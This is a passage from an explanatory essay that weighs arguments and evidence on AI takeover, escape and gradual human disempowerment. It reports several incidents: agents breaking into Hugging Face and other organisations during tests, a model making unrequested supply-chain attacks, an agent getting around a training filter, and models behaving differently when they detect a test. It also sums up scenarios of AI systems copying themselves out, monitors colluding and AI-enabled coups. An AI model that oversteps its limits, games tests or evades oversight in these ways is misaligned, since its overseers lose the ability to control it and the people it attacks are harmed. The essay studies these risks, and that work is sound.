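There have been other incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes another case, in which a Claude agent manipulated people during hacking tests that the UK AI Security Institute had permitted.

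The Institute, a government body, also tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off. The Next Web reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of the simulated runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task by tampering with software that others would install, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only completed attacks, so the increase may reflect greater skill at finishing them rather than greater willingness to break the rules.

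OpenAI then shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests.

In all these cases, systems disregarded limits while pursuing a task. None of the accounts describes a plan to rule or an attempt to gain lasting control over people. Several come from hacking tests, in which developers tell models to break into computer systems and often remove the models' safeguards, so the same models would probably behave better in ordinary work such as answering email. But misconduct outside such tests may be harder to notice.

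The cases still bear on Pinker's and LeCun's objection. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently were not seeking power for its own sake, but they broke into a company because its data seemed useful for passing a test. This supports the claim that a harmless goal can lead to harmful actions. It is much weaker evidence for the larger claim about takeover, because controlling a society would not help an agent pass a test that ends within days. Such control might help a system with a broader and more lasting aim, and companies are giving agents longer and more open-ended work.

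Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR, calls the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The phrase is fair if it means a warning about agents that ignore their instructions, but too strong if it means evidence that today's agents want to replace human government.

### Evidence that training can prevent this

Omohundro described his drives as tendencies that appear unless someone counteracts them, and developers have had some success in counteracting them. Kutasov and colleagues nearly eliminated Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour in tests by training it on conversations about ethical dilemmas. Tice and colleagues trained small models on documents about well-behaved AI, which greatly reduced the models' harmful choices. Both results are evidence against the idea that capable systems will inevitably resist control.

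The coffee robot problem also has a theoretical answer. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues showed in 2017 that an agent can have a reason to let people switch it off if it is unsure what they want. Suppose a robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking has an expected value of 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot lets its owner, who knows the action's true value, decide whether to switch it off, the owner will do so only if the action is bad, and the expected value is 6.

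The advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain about the owner's wishes, and it shrinks if the owner often decides badly. Like Turner's theorem, this result applies to an idealised agent, and developers cannot simply write such uncertainty into a language model. But it shows that even in a system that reasons perfectly, resistance to shutdown depends on how the system's aims are set up.

Low rates of misbehaviour are less reassuring when a company runs many agents. If 1% of 20,000 agents ignored their limits, that would be 200 agents, and if they all shared a message board, every agent could use what one discovered. Chan and colleagues add that recent generations of AI have become harder to oversee, and that reliably using AI systems to supervise other AI systems remains an unsolved problem. A low rate in tests is therefore good evidence of how agents behave in the situations tested,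 but weaker evidence of how they would behave on a long, unsupervised task.

The companies' own risk ratings support the same conclusion as the training results. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from its July models as low, and METR accepted that rating. The rating is compatible with the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed that month, because a model can misbehave without being able to cause a disaster. But Anthropic was assessing its own products, and METR could judge only from what the company showed it.

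OpenAI also rates its own models. In September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", its highest level for hacking danger, and released the model with restrictions. That rating measures what Astra could do, not what it is inclined to do. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of tests that came closer to measuring inclination. A developer's judgement of its own product can therefore go against its commercial interest, but outsiders still cannot check a company's decision that a model is safe enough.

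## How a rapid takeover could happen, and what stands in its way

A system with a reason to take power would still need the means to do it. In most accounts of a rapid takeover, AI systems use their numbers, speed and coordination to break into computers and obtain money. They use these to gain influence over people, and then gain control of the physical world through people and hacked equipment. There is good evidence that AI is acquiring skills for the early stages, but very little evidence about whether it could gain physical control.

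### Three accounts of a takeover

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence made with present methods would kill everyone. They don't claim to know how. A novice can be sure of losing to the chess program Stockfish without predicting its moves, and they think people would be in the same position against a superintelligence. They illustrate this with a story about an AI called Sable, which secretly copies itself out of the company that made it. It gathers money and human helpers, and later causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on AI for medicine and labour. Sable needs people to keep its computers running, so it doesn't kill everyone until machines can replace them.

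The comparison with chess leaves out resources. Chess players start with equal pieces, whereas an AI would start without land, factories or an army. A grandmaster with an extra queen should beat the best engine in a slow game. The main dispute, which chess can't settle, is how far ability can make up for a lack of resources in the real world.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario written by a group of forecasters, describes how AI could take over without having to escape. An American company relies on an AI system for research and finds evidence that it is misaligned, but a small committee keeps using it because a Chinese rival is only months behind. The system's successor wins the government's trust, helps build a robot economy and strikes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. It kills people only when it no longer needs their work. In the scenario's other ending,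 the committee votes to slow down and people keep control.

*How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a co-author of the scenario, describes how an AI could take this route. It "just waits", behaving like today's assistants until it does most jobs and advises the people who still make decisions.

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT, gave a third account in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026. He now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and deciding what happens on Earth, while anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person resisting the US military. Christiano sees a high risk of this within three years.

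Christiano starts from the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents ended up controlling the computers that ran their own test. According to Wiblin's summary, the main things missing for a full takeover were agents that treated people as obstacles and had the ambition to take over completely. 24 Chasa's *Экспeрт от OpenAI* reports Christiano's view that, in a worse case, the systems could take control of one company, spread across the internet, take over other organisations and win people to their side.

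| | Yudkowsky and Soares | *AI 2027* | Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it starts | Secret escape from the developer | Inside the developer, with permission | Inside the developer, when cheating gets out of hand |
| Route to physical power | Human helpers, then machines | Governments let AI run factories and military systems | Hacked organisations and human allies, then robots and weapons |
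| Best chance to stop it | Before anyone builds it | When evidence of misalignment appears | Before AI becomes too capable to control |
| Fate of people | Everyone dies | People die in one ending and keep control in the other | Many deaths are reasonably likely, but survival is possible |

Christiano's account is the closest to something that has happened, but it requires a small goal to grow into a very large one. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds this growth plausible, since a system that has compromised a company to get a high score may need to protect that position. He also notes that the process could end if the AI got its reward and stopped seeking further control, decided that the risk was too great, or was too slow to prevent people from noticing.

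### Getting computers and money

A company can run many fast copies of a model. These copies also share the same training, so they might cooperate more readily than strangers would. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident did cooperate.

A system that escaped would lose much of this advantage. Chan and colleagues estimate that AI running on all of OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers. If escaped copies obtained a thousandth as much computing power, they could do the work of 20,000 by the same estimate. That would be a large organisation, but far smaller than the governments and companies looking for it. This is a good reason to take the routes that begin inside a developer more seriously than a secret escape.

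The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether AI models can take over a simulated company network without help. The attack takes 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. But the network had no active defenders, and setting off an alarm had no consequences, so the Institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

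The break-in at Hugging Face was real, which removes some of that doubt. It also shows that entering a network is different from keeping control of it, because Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack three days after it ended.

To copy itself, a model needs several skills, such as obtaining computing power, moving its own files and keeping the new copy running. The Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) tested these skills with 20 groups of tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, scored above 50% on 15 of the groups when at least one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. That standard is generous, since a model that succeeds 7% of the time has about an even chance of passing. The models had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. According to the Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best success rates on such tasks rose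 from about 5% in 2023 to about 60% in 2025.

These results are old for a fast-moving field, so today's models would probably do better. But the tasks test the skills separately and in simplified environments. An escaped model would have to combine those skills, pay its bills for months and replace any copy that someone shut down.

An AI system might earn the money honestly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports Christiano's figures for a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI systems did under 2% of the jobs acceptably a year ago and now do around 40%. The test doesn't measure whether an AI could find clients, open accounts and avoid attention. Ordinary freelance income would also buy very little computing compared with what a frontier developer has, so to grow quickly, a system would have to steal or persuade someone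 to invest.

### Influence over people

The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The donation result is stronger evidence of persuasion than the results of earlier studies that only asked people whether their opinions had changed.

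Recruiting people for a takeover would be much harder than persuading them to donate. Donating is a single legal act that most people approve of. Helping an AI against one's own government would be risky and might take months, giving friends and officials time to argue against it. Even an AI three times as persuasive as human canvassers could fail to persuade most people. If canvassers persuaded 5% of the people they spoke to, the AI would persuade 15%.

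But an AI would not have to persuade most people, because a few employees with the right access could matter more than millions of voters. Some might help for money without knowing whom they were working for. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has long studied such scenarios, suggested in an older interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, that AI systems could offer technology and other advantages to countries that cooperated with them. People have used local allies this way before. Hernán Cortés brought only hundreds of Spaniards to Mexico in 1519, but many thousands of the Aztecs' enemies fought beside them. Smallpox also helped him, so the conquest doesn't show that alliances alone are enough.

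It may be easier for an AI to confuse people than to win their loyalty. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's argument that an AI could set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut down AI systems in an emergency, the public might not know whether AI had caused the problem or whether officials or technology companies were abusing it. This is the most convincing part of the argument about influence, because people already distrust governments and AI companies. The AI would only have to delay a decision. Neither the persuasion study nor any other experiment described here tests this.

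### Control of physical systems

In his second lecture, Christiano said that more powerful AI could create new weapons and take over robots and other infrastructure, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He imagines billions of systems that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster, and based on recent progress, he thinks they could exist within four years. Many of today's defences might well fail against such systems. But this scenario assumes superintelligence, which the earlier steps were supposed to make less necessary.

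In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) doubts that rogue agents escaping from tests are early signs of AI overthrowing governments by force. He thinks that seizing military power is much harder than the scenarios suggest, and that talk of dramatic takeovers may alienate the national security officials whose help is needed. He considers poorly controlled military AI a serious danger even without a takeover, and recommends working on that first.

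He quotes a version of the argument by Ajeya Cotra of METR, in which a rogue group of agents comes to control an AI company and the development of its future models. Governments and armed forces may by then depend on those models completely, which would let the agents seize "hard power". Software could get weapons this way, but only if people first made themselves dependent on it, much as the builders of Colossus do in Jones's novel. A country can make such a seizure harder by ensuring that its weapons and communications can work without any one company's AI. Slow adoption would also delay it.

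Even after seizing weapons, an AI would need an economy. People would still have to keep its data centres running, and they could stop working or cut the power. Making advanced chips is even harder. A leading chip factory takes years to build and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML knows how to make, with parts from hundreds of suppliers. An AI that captured all of this would still need most of the workers.

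An AI that depended on human labour could use threats to keep people working, as many human rulers have. Its dependence would therefore be more likely to stop it from killing everyone than from ruling them. It would protect people's freedom only if enough of them could organise and refuse to work.

Physical experiments would slow an AI down as well. If testing a new machine takes three months, a developer can try a thousand designs at once but can learn from the results only four times a year. Very good simulations would reduce the number of tests but not eliminate them. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could become so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it. He may be right about the system's ability to learn, but it could still build things only as fast as factories and machines work.

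### Acting unseen against defenders with AI

A weak system would have to hide until it was strong enough to win openly. Long plans make hiding difficult, because each step is another chance to be caught. If defenders had a 2% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps in the Institute's simulated attack, the attacker would finish unnoticed 52% of the time. At 5% a step, this falls to 19%. These detection rates are only illustrative, but they show how much the simulation's lack of defenders could matter.

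Having many copies of an AI can also make secrecy harder. If each of 1,000 copies had one chance in a thousand of revealing the plan, and they behaved independently, the chance that all of them would keep quiet would be about 37%. With 10,000 copies, it would be less than one in 20,000. But copies of the same model may not behave independently. If training gave them all the same reason to keep a secret, adding more copies would hardly increase the risk of exposure.

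The same uncertainty affects the defenders' use of AI. Defenders can run thousands of copies to find security flaws, watch other agents and check their work. Developers could also let defenders use a new model before attackers have anything as good. Repairing the flaws is still a burden, and hurried repairs can cause new problems. Zvi's *AI #195* mentions a rise in computer failures in November that organisations attributed to causes such as rushed security fixes rather than attacks.

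Shulman worries that the AI systems assigned to watch one another might all want a takeover. They could then wait for an opportunity and act together. Using models from different developers would make this less likely, but models trained by similar methods on similar text might share some faults. Defenders would therefore be wise to keep some means of detection that doesn't rely on AI, such as physical records of electricity use and network traffic.

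Some sceptics think that competition alone will prevent a takeover. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate with Shapira, Prakash Narayanan argues that many competing groups and the need to pay for every data centre will stop any one AI from taking control. Rivals would have good reason to resist an AI that threatened them all. But competition also makes developers reluctant to slow down, and in the *AI 2027* scenario the rival systems make a deal. Narayanan puts the risk at "literally zero", which is far more certain than his argument justifies.

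### Whether developers can still stop their systems

The pauses of August and September 2026 are the best evidence that AI developers can pause their work. For two weeks in August, OpenAI halted training aimed at deployment, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had stopped external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

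On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got around an internet filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reports that the company stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. Nothing in these accounts suggests the models resisted. OpenAI had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, by November, so the interruption did not permanently stop its progress.

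These cases show that a developer can stop systems running on its own computers once it knows of a problem, but they are weaker evidence that it would find out in time. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out. That week's delay did not prevent a recovery, but a similar delay could be much more dangerous if the agents could copy themselves elsewhere or disrupt the investigation.

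Tests may also give too little warning. Christiano said in his third lecture that models can already detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour to suit what the evaluator seems to want. If a more capable model behaved well only under observation, a developer might have no reason to stop it until after release. By then customers and public services might depend on it, so shutting it down would cause immediate harm. The staff might also need AI's help to understand what had gone wrong.

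Theft of a model could remove the option of stopping, because switching off the original would not affect the stolen copy. Christiano thinks security at the leading developers is too weak to protect a very powerful model. Zvi adds that a developer whose model was stolen would be in a close race with someone even less able to handle it safely. A government that considered further development dangerous would then have to choose between continuing anyway and stopping while an adversary continued. Christiano calls this "one of the most likely ways" to end up in an extremely bad situation.

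He proposes slowing down now, while it is comparatively easy, and using the time to improve security and the ability to slow down again. He wants developers to stop training bigger and smarter models for the moment, rather than give up AI. The summer's pauses partly support him, since developers found weaknesses and corrected some of them without a disaster. But they also count against relying on short voluntary pauses, because an agent got past OpenAI's controls again less than a month after the company resumed its largest run. Whether a longer pause would help depends on rivals also pausing or on security good enough to keep them from catching up by theft.

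BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* quotes Christiano as calling the results of incidents so far "very small-scale harms". He worries that similar failures in much more powerful systems could be impossible to reverse.

### Why extinction is a different outcome

An AI could dominate humanity without causing extinction if it gained so much control that people couldn't take it back. Extinction would require every person to die, including those on remote islands and in bunkers. A disaster that killed 99.99% of the world's eight billion people would still leave about 800,000 alive. Some survivors might die later for lack of food or medicine, but anyone who argues that humanity would go extinct has to explain why all of them would die.

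RAND, an American research institute that works on national security, examined this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer and his colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then worked through three possible routes, which The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists as nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. Despite that headline, the study was an analysis of scenarios, not a war game.

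The researchers concluded that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to cause. An AI would need to aim for extinction, control important physical systems, get help from people or be able to deceive them, and keep operating without human maintenance. According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, the researchers considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war or climate change. Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem more real to him than AI doom.

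The RAND study is good evidence against the idea that any powerful AI that turned hostile would quickly kill everyone. It is less reassuring about the case Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, a superintelligence that could invent methods the researchers had not considered. No study of known methods can rule that out, though the possibility of unknown methods doesn't show that any of them would work. Most importantly, RAND asked about extinction, so its conclusion doesn't show how hard it would be for AI to take control and leave people alive.

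In their failure-mode analysis of October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation could never recover, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose their influence for good. For each route to these outcomes, they ask what would have to happen at every stage and which barriers could prevent it. In a typical route to extinction, a harmful action spreads, attempts to stop it fail, a worldwide catastrophe follows, and humanity fails to survive or recover. Permanent disempowerment can happen without such a catastrophe.

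They conclude that every link in such a chain needs its own evidence, and that blocking one essential link reduces the risk from that route but not necessarily from others. They also describe a gap between what AI can do and people's ability to control it, but they don't calculate the gap or estimate a probability of catastrophe because there is no common unit for measuring both. Their analysis can help find missing steps in an argument, but it can't show how likely the whole chain is, and it doesn't justify inferring extinction from a model's success in a hacking test.

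An AI that didn't care about its own survival could also cause extinction without dominating anyone. Astral Codex Ten points out that killing everyone too early would stop the power plants and switch off the data centres, so only an AI with very strange goals would do it. An AI that wanted to keep running would have reason to spare people while it needed their labour. That reason would weaken as robots took over the work, so people who survived a takeover could be in more danger years later than on the day it happened.

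## How people could lose control gradually

Human governments need people to work for them, as an AI without robots would, and this need may protect ordinary people as much as elections do. If so, AI could cause people to lose control of their societies without any takeover, by making their work unnecessary.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why economies, cultures and states mostly give people things they want. One reason is that people influence these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. People also influence them without trying, because the systems can't run without human work. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because they are paid to do useful work. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and payment for labour has been about 60% for over a century.

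Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this unplanned influence matters more than deliberate influence. It is easy to overlook because every society has always had it. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to work that machines could not do. AI might be able to do that work too.

### From taxes on wages to taxes on automated firms

A state's budget shows how the change could happen. Imagine a country that taxes all wages and profits at 30%.

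| | Before automation | Partly automated | Almost fully automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Profits | 40 | 90 | 270 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 45 | 90 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 40% | 10% |

At the start, the government has good reasons to look after its workers. Healthy, educated people earn more and pay more tax, and a general strike would stop profits as well as wages. Then firms find that AI does many jobs more cheaply. In the middle column, total wages are as high as ever, so many people may notice nothing wrong, but most government revenue already comes from profits. By the last column, the state is three times as rich as at the start, and workers provide a tenth of its revenue.

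Such a state can easily afford to support everyone who has lost a job, and at first it probably does. But its incentives have changed. If a region has enough spare electricity for either a data centre or a new town, the data centre now brings in far more tax. Schools, which used to produce future taxpayers, are now mainly an expense. People can still protest, but the government loses little if they stop working, and it can manage without their cooperation once AI does the policing and paperwork.

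Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income such as oil revenue. Such a government has less need to bargain with taxpayers, and it can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway had been a democracy for decades when it struck oil in 1969, and it remained one. Political scientists also disagree about how general the pattern is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo found in 2011 that countries did not usually become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. But even an oil state needs people as soldiers and officials. A state with enough capable AI might not, so its government could become more independent of its people than any oil state has been.

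Culture also depends on people. Ideas spread only if people repeat them, and a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and consumed much of a society's culture, a harmful ideology could survive without many human believers. People might still enjoy more art and conversation than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to the Indigenous peoples of North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than before but have little influence on the states around them. This argument is more speculative than the one about taxes, because nobody knows which ideas AI systems would favour if left to themselves.

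### Why nobody has to intend it

None of this requires superintelligence or hostile aims. Every system could do exactly what its owner asked, such as cutting a firm's costs or collecting a tax, and together they could still produce a result that hardly anyone would have chosen. Training individual models to follow instructions would therefore not be enough to prevent such a result.

Someone who sees where this leads may still be unable to opt out alone. Suppose a delivery company keeps people to approve every route and price, which raises its costs by 5%. If its profit margin is 4% and its rivals let AI decide, it must either raise prices and lose customers or lose money on every delivery. Its rivals can also expand by renting more computers, while it has to train more staff and pay employment taxes. Countries face similar pressure. A government that keeps slower human officials and soldiers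 may fall behind in trade or war, and one that taxes automated firms heavily may drive them abroad.

A law that required human approval at every delivery company would remove the disadvantage. Kulveit and colleagues reply that firms that profit from automation will use their money to influence lawmakers and the public, as tobacco companies did for decades. But many governments eventually restricted smoking, so the example also shows that a rich industry can fail to prevent regulation.

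Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their feedback loops all make matters worse, he argues, and none leads people to push back. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička also expects people to act on their beliefs about AI, much as frightened customers can ruin a sound bank, so serious conflict could begin well before AI does most of the work.

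Jedlička is probably right that people would resist. Their success would depend on when they started, because workers have the most bargaining power while employers and governments still need them. In the imaginary country, a general strike is a serious threat before automation but only a minor nuisance by the end. People would have to object during the prosperous middle period, when the harm is still hard to see.

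### How a few people could use AI to take power

A small group could also take power deliberately. In Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills useful for seizing power, such as planning, hacking and designing weapons. They think the people most likely to attempt a coup with such AI are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

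Today, people who try to seize power need a great deal of help. The forum summary *AI-enabled coups* points out that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants. Those people can refuse, as in August 1991, when members of an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

Suppose a coup needs ten commanders, and each has an independent 80% chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is only 11%. If AI replaces eight of them and always obeys, the chance rises to 64%. Real commanders watch what the others do, so these numbers are only illustrative, but a coup gets easier when fewer people have to cooperate.

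Davidson and his colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves instead of to the law or the institution. Someone could give a system a secret loyalty that inspectors would find hard to detect. A few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous abilities. Some of the conditions for this already exist, since companies use their newest models internally before anyone else can.

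AI might also make a coup harder. If developers trained a military system to refuse plainly illegal orders, every copy would refuse. But whoever controlled the training could remove that refusal, so the safeguard works only if no small group controls the training. Chan and colleagues suggest that checks on power are more likely to survive if advanced AI spreads to many owners.

Gradual loss of control could make a coup easier. An army might replace soldiers with machines simply to save lives and money, leaving few people who could refuse a later president's orders. Some people have always been willing to seize power, so this danger depends mainly on whether AI can replace soldiers and officials, and whether institutions let too few people command it.

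### The case for treating AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known opposing case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI normal in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which transformed society but left people and institutions time to shape the changes. They expect AI's largest effects to take decades, with people in control throughout.

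Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which also depends on what people connect it to and allow it to decide. Becoming better at law does not give a model the authority to sign contracts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that many limits on AI's power lie outside the system, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

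A new ability has to pass through four stages before it changes society:

1. Researchers develop a method.
2. Companies turn it into a useful product.
3. People learn to use the product.
4. Organisations and laws change to make full use of it.

The last stage can be extremely slow. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not replacing it. Even the third stage can take longer than expected. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered reasoning models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

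Predictions that AI will replace workers can be wrong, as one was in radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction.

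Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they describe software development as a "decide-execute-deliver sandwich". AI speeds up the execution, but somebody still has to decide what to build and deliver something that works for the customer. They believe that better models alone won't automate deciding and delivering.

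This is a strong argument about speed, but gradual disempowerment can be slow. A forum reply, *AI is not normal technology*, points out that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first without AI being like earlier technologies. Kulveit and colleagues could accept every delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe and still expect the share of tax revenue that comes from wages to fall, over forty years instead of ten. The more important disagreement is about whether people who supervise AI will keep real power. An official who has to review 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. She has the authority to reject them but will rarely have time to find a reason to. If she uses another AI to check them, her judgement depends on that system.

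Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". The Hugging Face break-in and the later lapse at OpenAI are evidence against this, though developers regained control both times. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement succeeds. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, published in July 2026, Narayanan repeated that the framework holds unless something like that breaks continuity with the past. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed isn't such a break, but it makes the exception more relevant.

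Slow adoption gives less protection against a deliberate seizure of power. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) acknowledges that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Someone who wanted to replace an army would still have to buy, test and integrate the machines, which could take years. But the head of an AI company who used a secret model for hacking would face few of these delays.

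In the same essay they warn against giving governments sweeping emergency powers over AI, such as the power to approve every new model. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening many separate defences, from the security of hospital computers to checks on synthetic DNA orders. Their warning matters more if heads of state are among the people most likely to attempt a coup. A government that alone decided who could use the best models would have the exclusive access that Davidson and his colleagues fear.

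### Whether votes, ownership and law are enough

Pensioners show that people can have influence without working. Most no longer have jobs, but they vote in large numbers, own houses and shares, and can take a government to court. Politicians are careful not to offend them. Perhaps everyone could live like this, with shares in automated firms replacing wages and a constitution protecting their rights.

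But pensioners' claims depend on other people's labour. Judges, police officers and officials enforce them, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to need a pension themselves. Votes and shares also depend on enforcement, so that election losers leave office and shareholders can collect profits. If AI does the enforcing, fewer people could refuse to help a government break its promises. Kulveit and colleagues also note that a government which supplies people's income through redistribution gains economic power over them while they lose theirs over it.

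Alaska has tried something similar on a small scale. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident a yearly share of the earnings from its oil fund. The payments are popular, but in 2016 the governor cut them by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could.

People could therefore keep their claims long after their labour is no longer needed, especially where institutions are strong before automation begins. The greater danger is that lost rights would be harder to recover. Rulers have often granted or restored rights because they needed soldiers, taxpayers or peace in the factories. Elections could also continue but matter less, if politicians relied on AI to recommend new laws, write them and explain existing ones.

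### Adoption, jobs and review in 2026

So far, firms have adopted AI at a pace closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, reaching half would take almost five more years. Large firms are moving faster. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of companies with revenue above a billion dollars were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

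Software also fits the sandwich. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. AI had made writing code much faster without doing the same for producing software that people wanted.

There is no sign yet of mass unemployment. In May, Narayanan and Kapoor summarised the journalist Derek Thompson's observation that American unemployment was below 5% and that employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But evidence about the models of early 2026 can't show what much better ones would do, so it is too early to reject, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, the idea that mass layoffs will follow once AI reaches a certain level of ability.

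Young workers are the main exception. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. AI may not have caused the whole gap, since young people are also the first to suffer when firms hire less for other reasons. But the pattern resembles what Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and individuals stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to replace. If firms hire few beginners now, they will later have fewer experienced people who can tell when an AI is wrong.

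Layoff figures could miss this, because a firm that stops recruiting graduates has no layoff to report. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes that in March 2025 New York became the first American state to ask about AI on its official notices of mass layoffs, but those notices would not capture a hiring freeze.

AI companies have gone furthest in letting agents work without close review. Chan and colleagues report that some of their research staff now delegate all their coding, and Claude does about a quarter of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision. Other firms use agents too, but adoption surveys don't show how often anyone checks the work. OpenAI's pause in September suggests that even heavy users can still take decisions back from agents. Doing so would be much harder for a bank or tax office that had dismissed the people who used to do the work.

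No government yet gets most of its revenue from taxing automated firms, so the political part of the argument remains untested. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much money AI spends unsupervised. Unemployment may be a poor early warning. In the imaginary country, total wages hold steady while the share of tax revenue that comes from wages falls from 60% to 40%.

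## What expert forecasts say, and how much they are worth

Nobody can measure most of the steps between today's AI and a loss of human control, so reporters and officials often ask experts for probabilities. Their answers address three separate questions: when general AI or superintelligence will arrive, whether people would lose control of it, and whether that would be a catastrophe. An engineer who expects superintelligence by 2030 may expect it to follow instructions. People can lose control and still live comfortably, as in Asimov's story about the Machines, and AI could help cause a terrible pandemic while people stay in control.

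### When general AI might arrive

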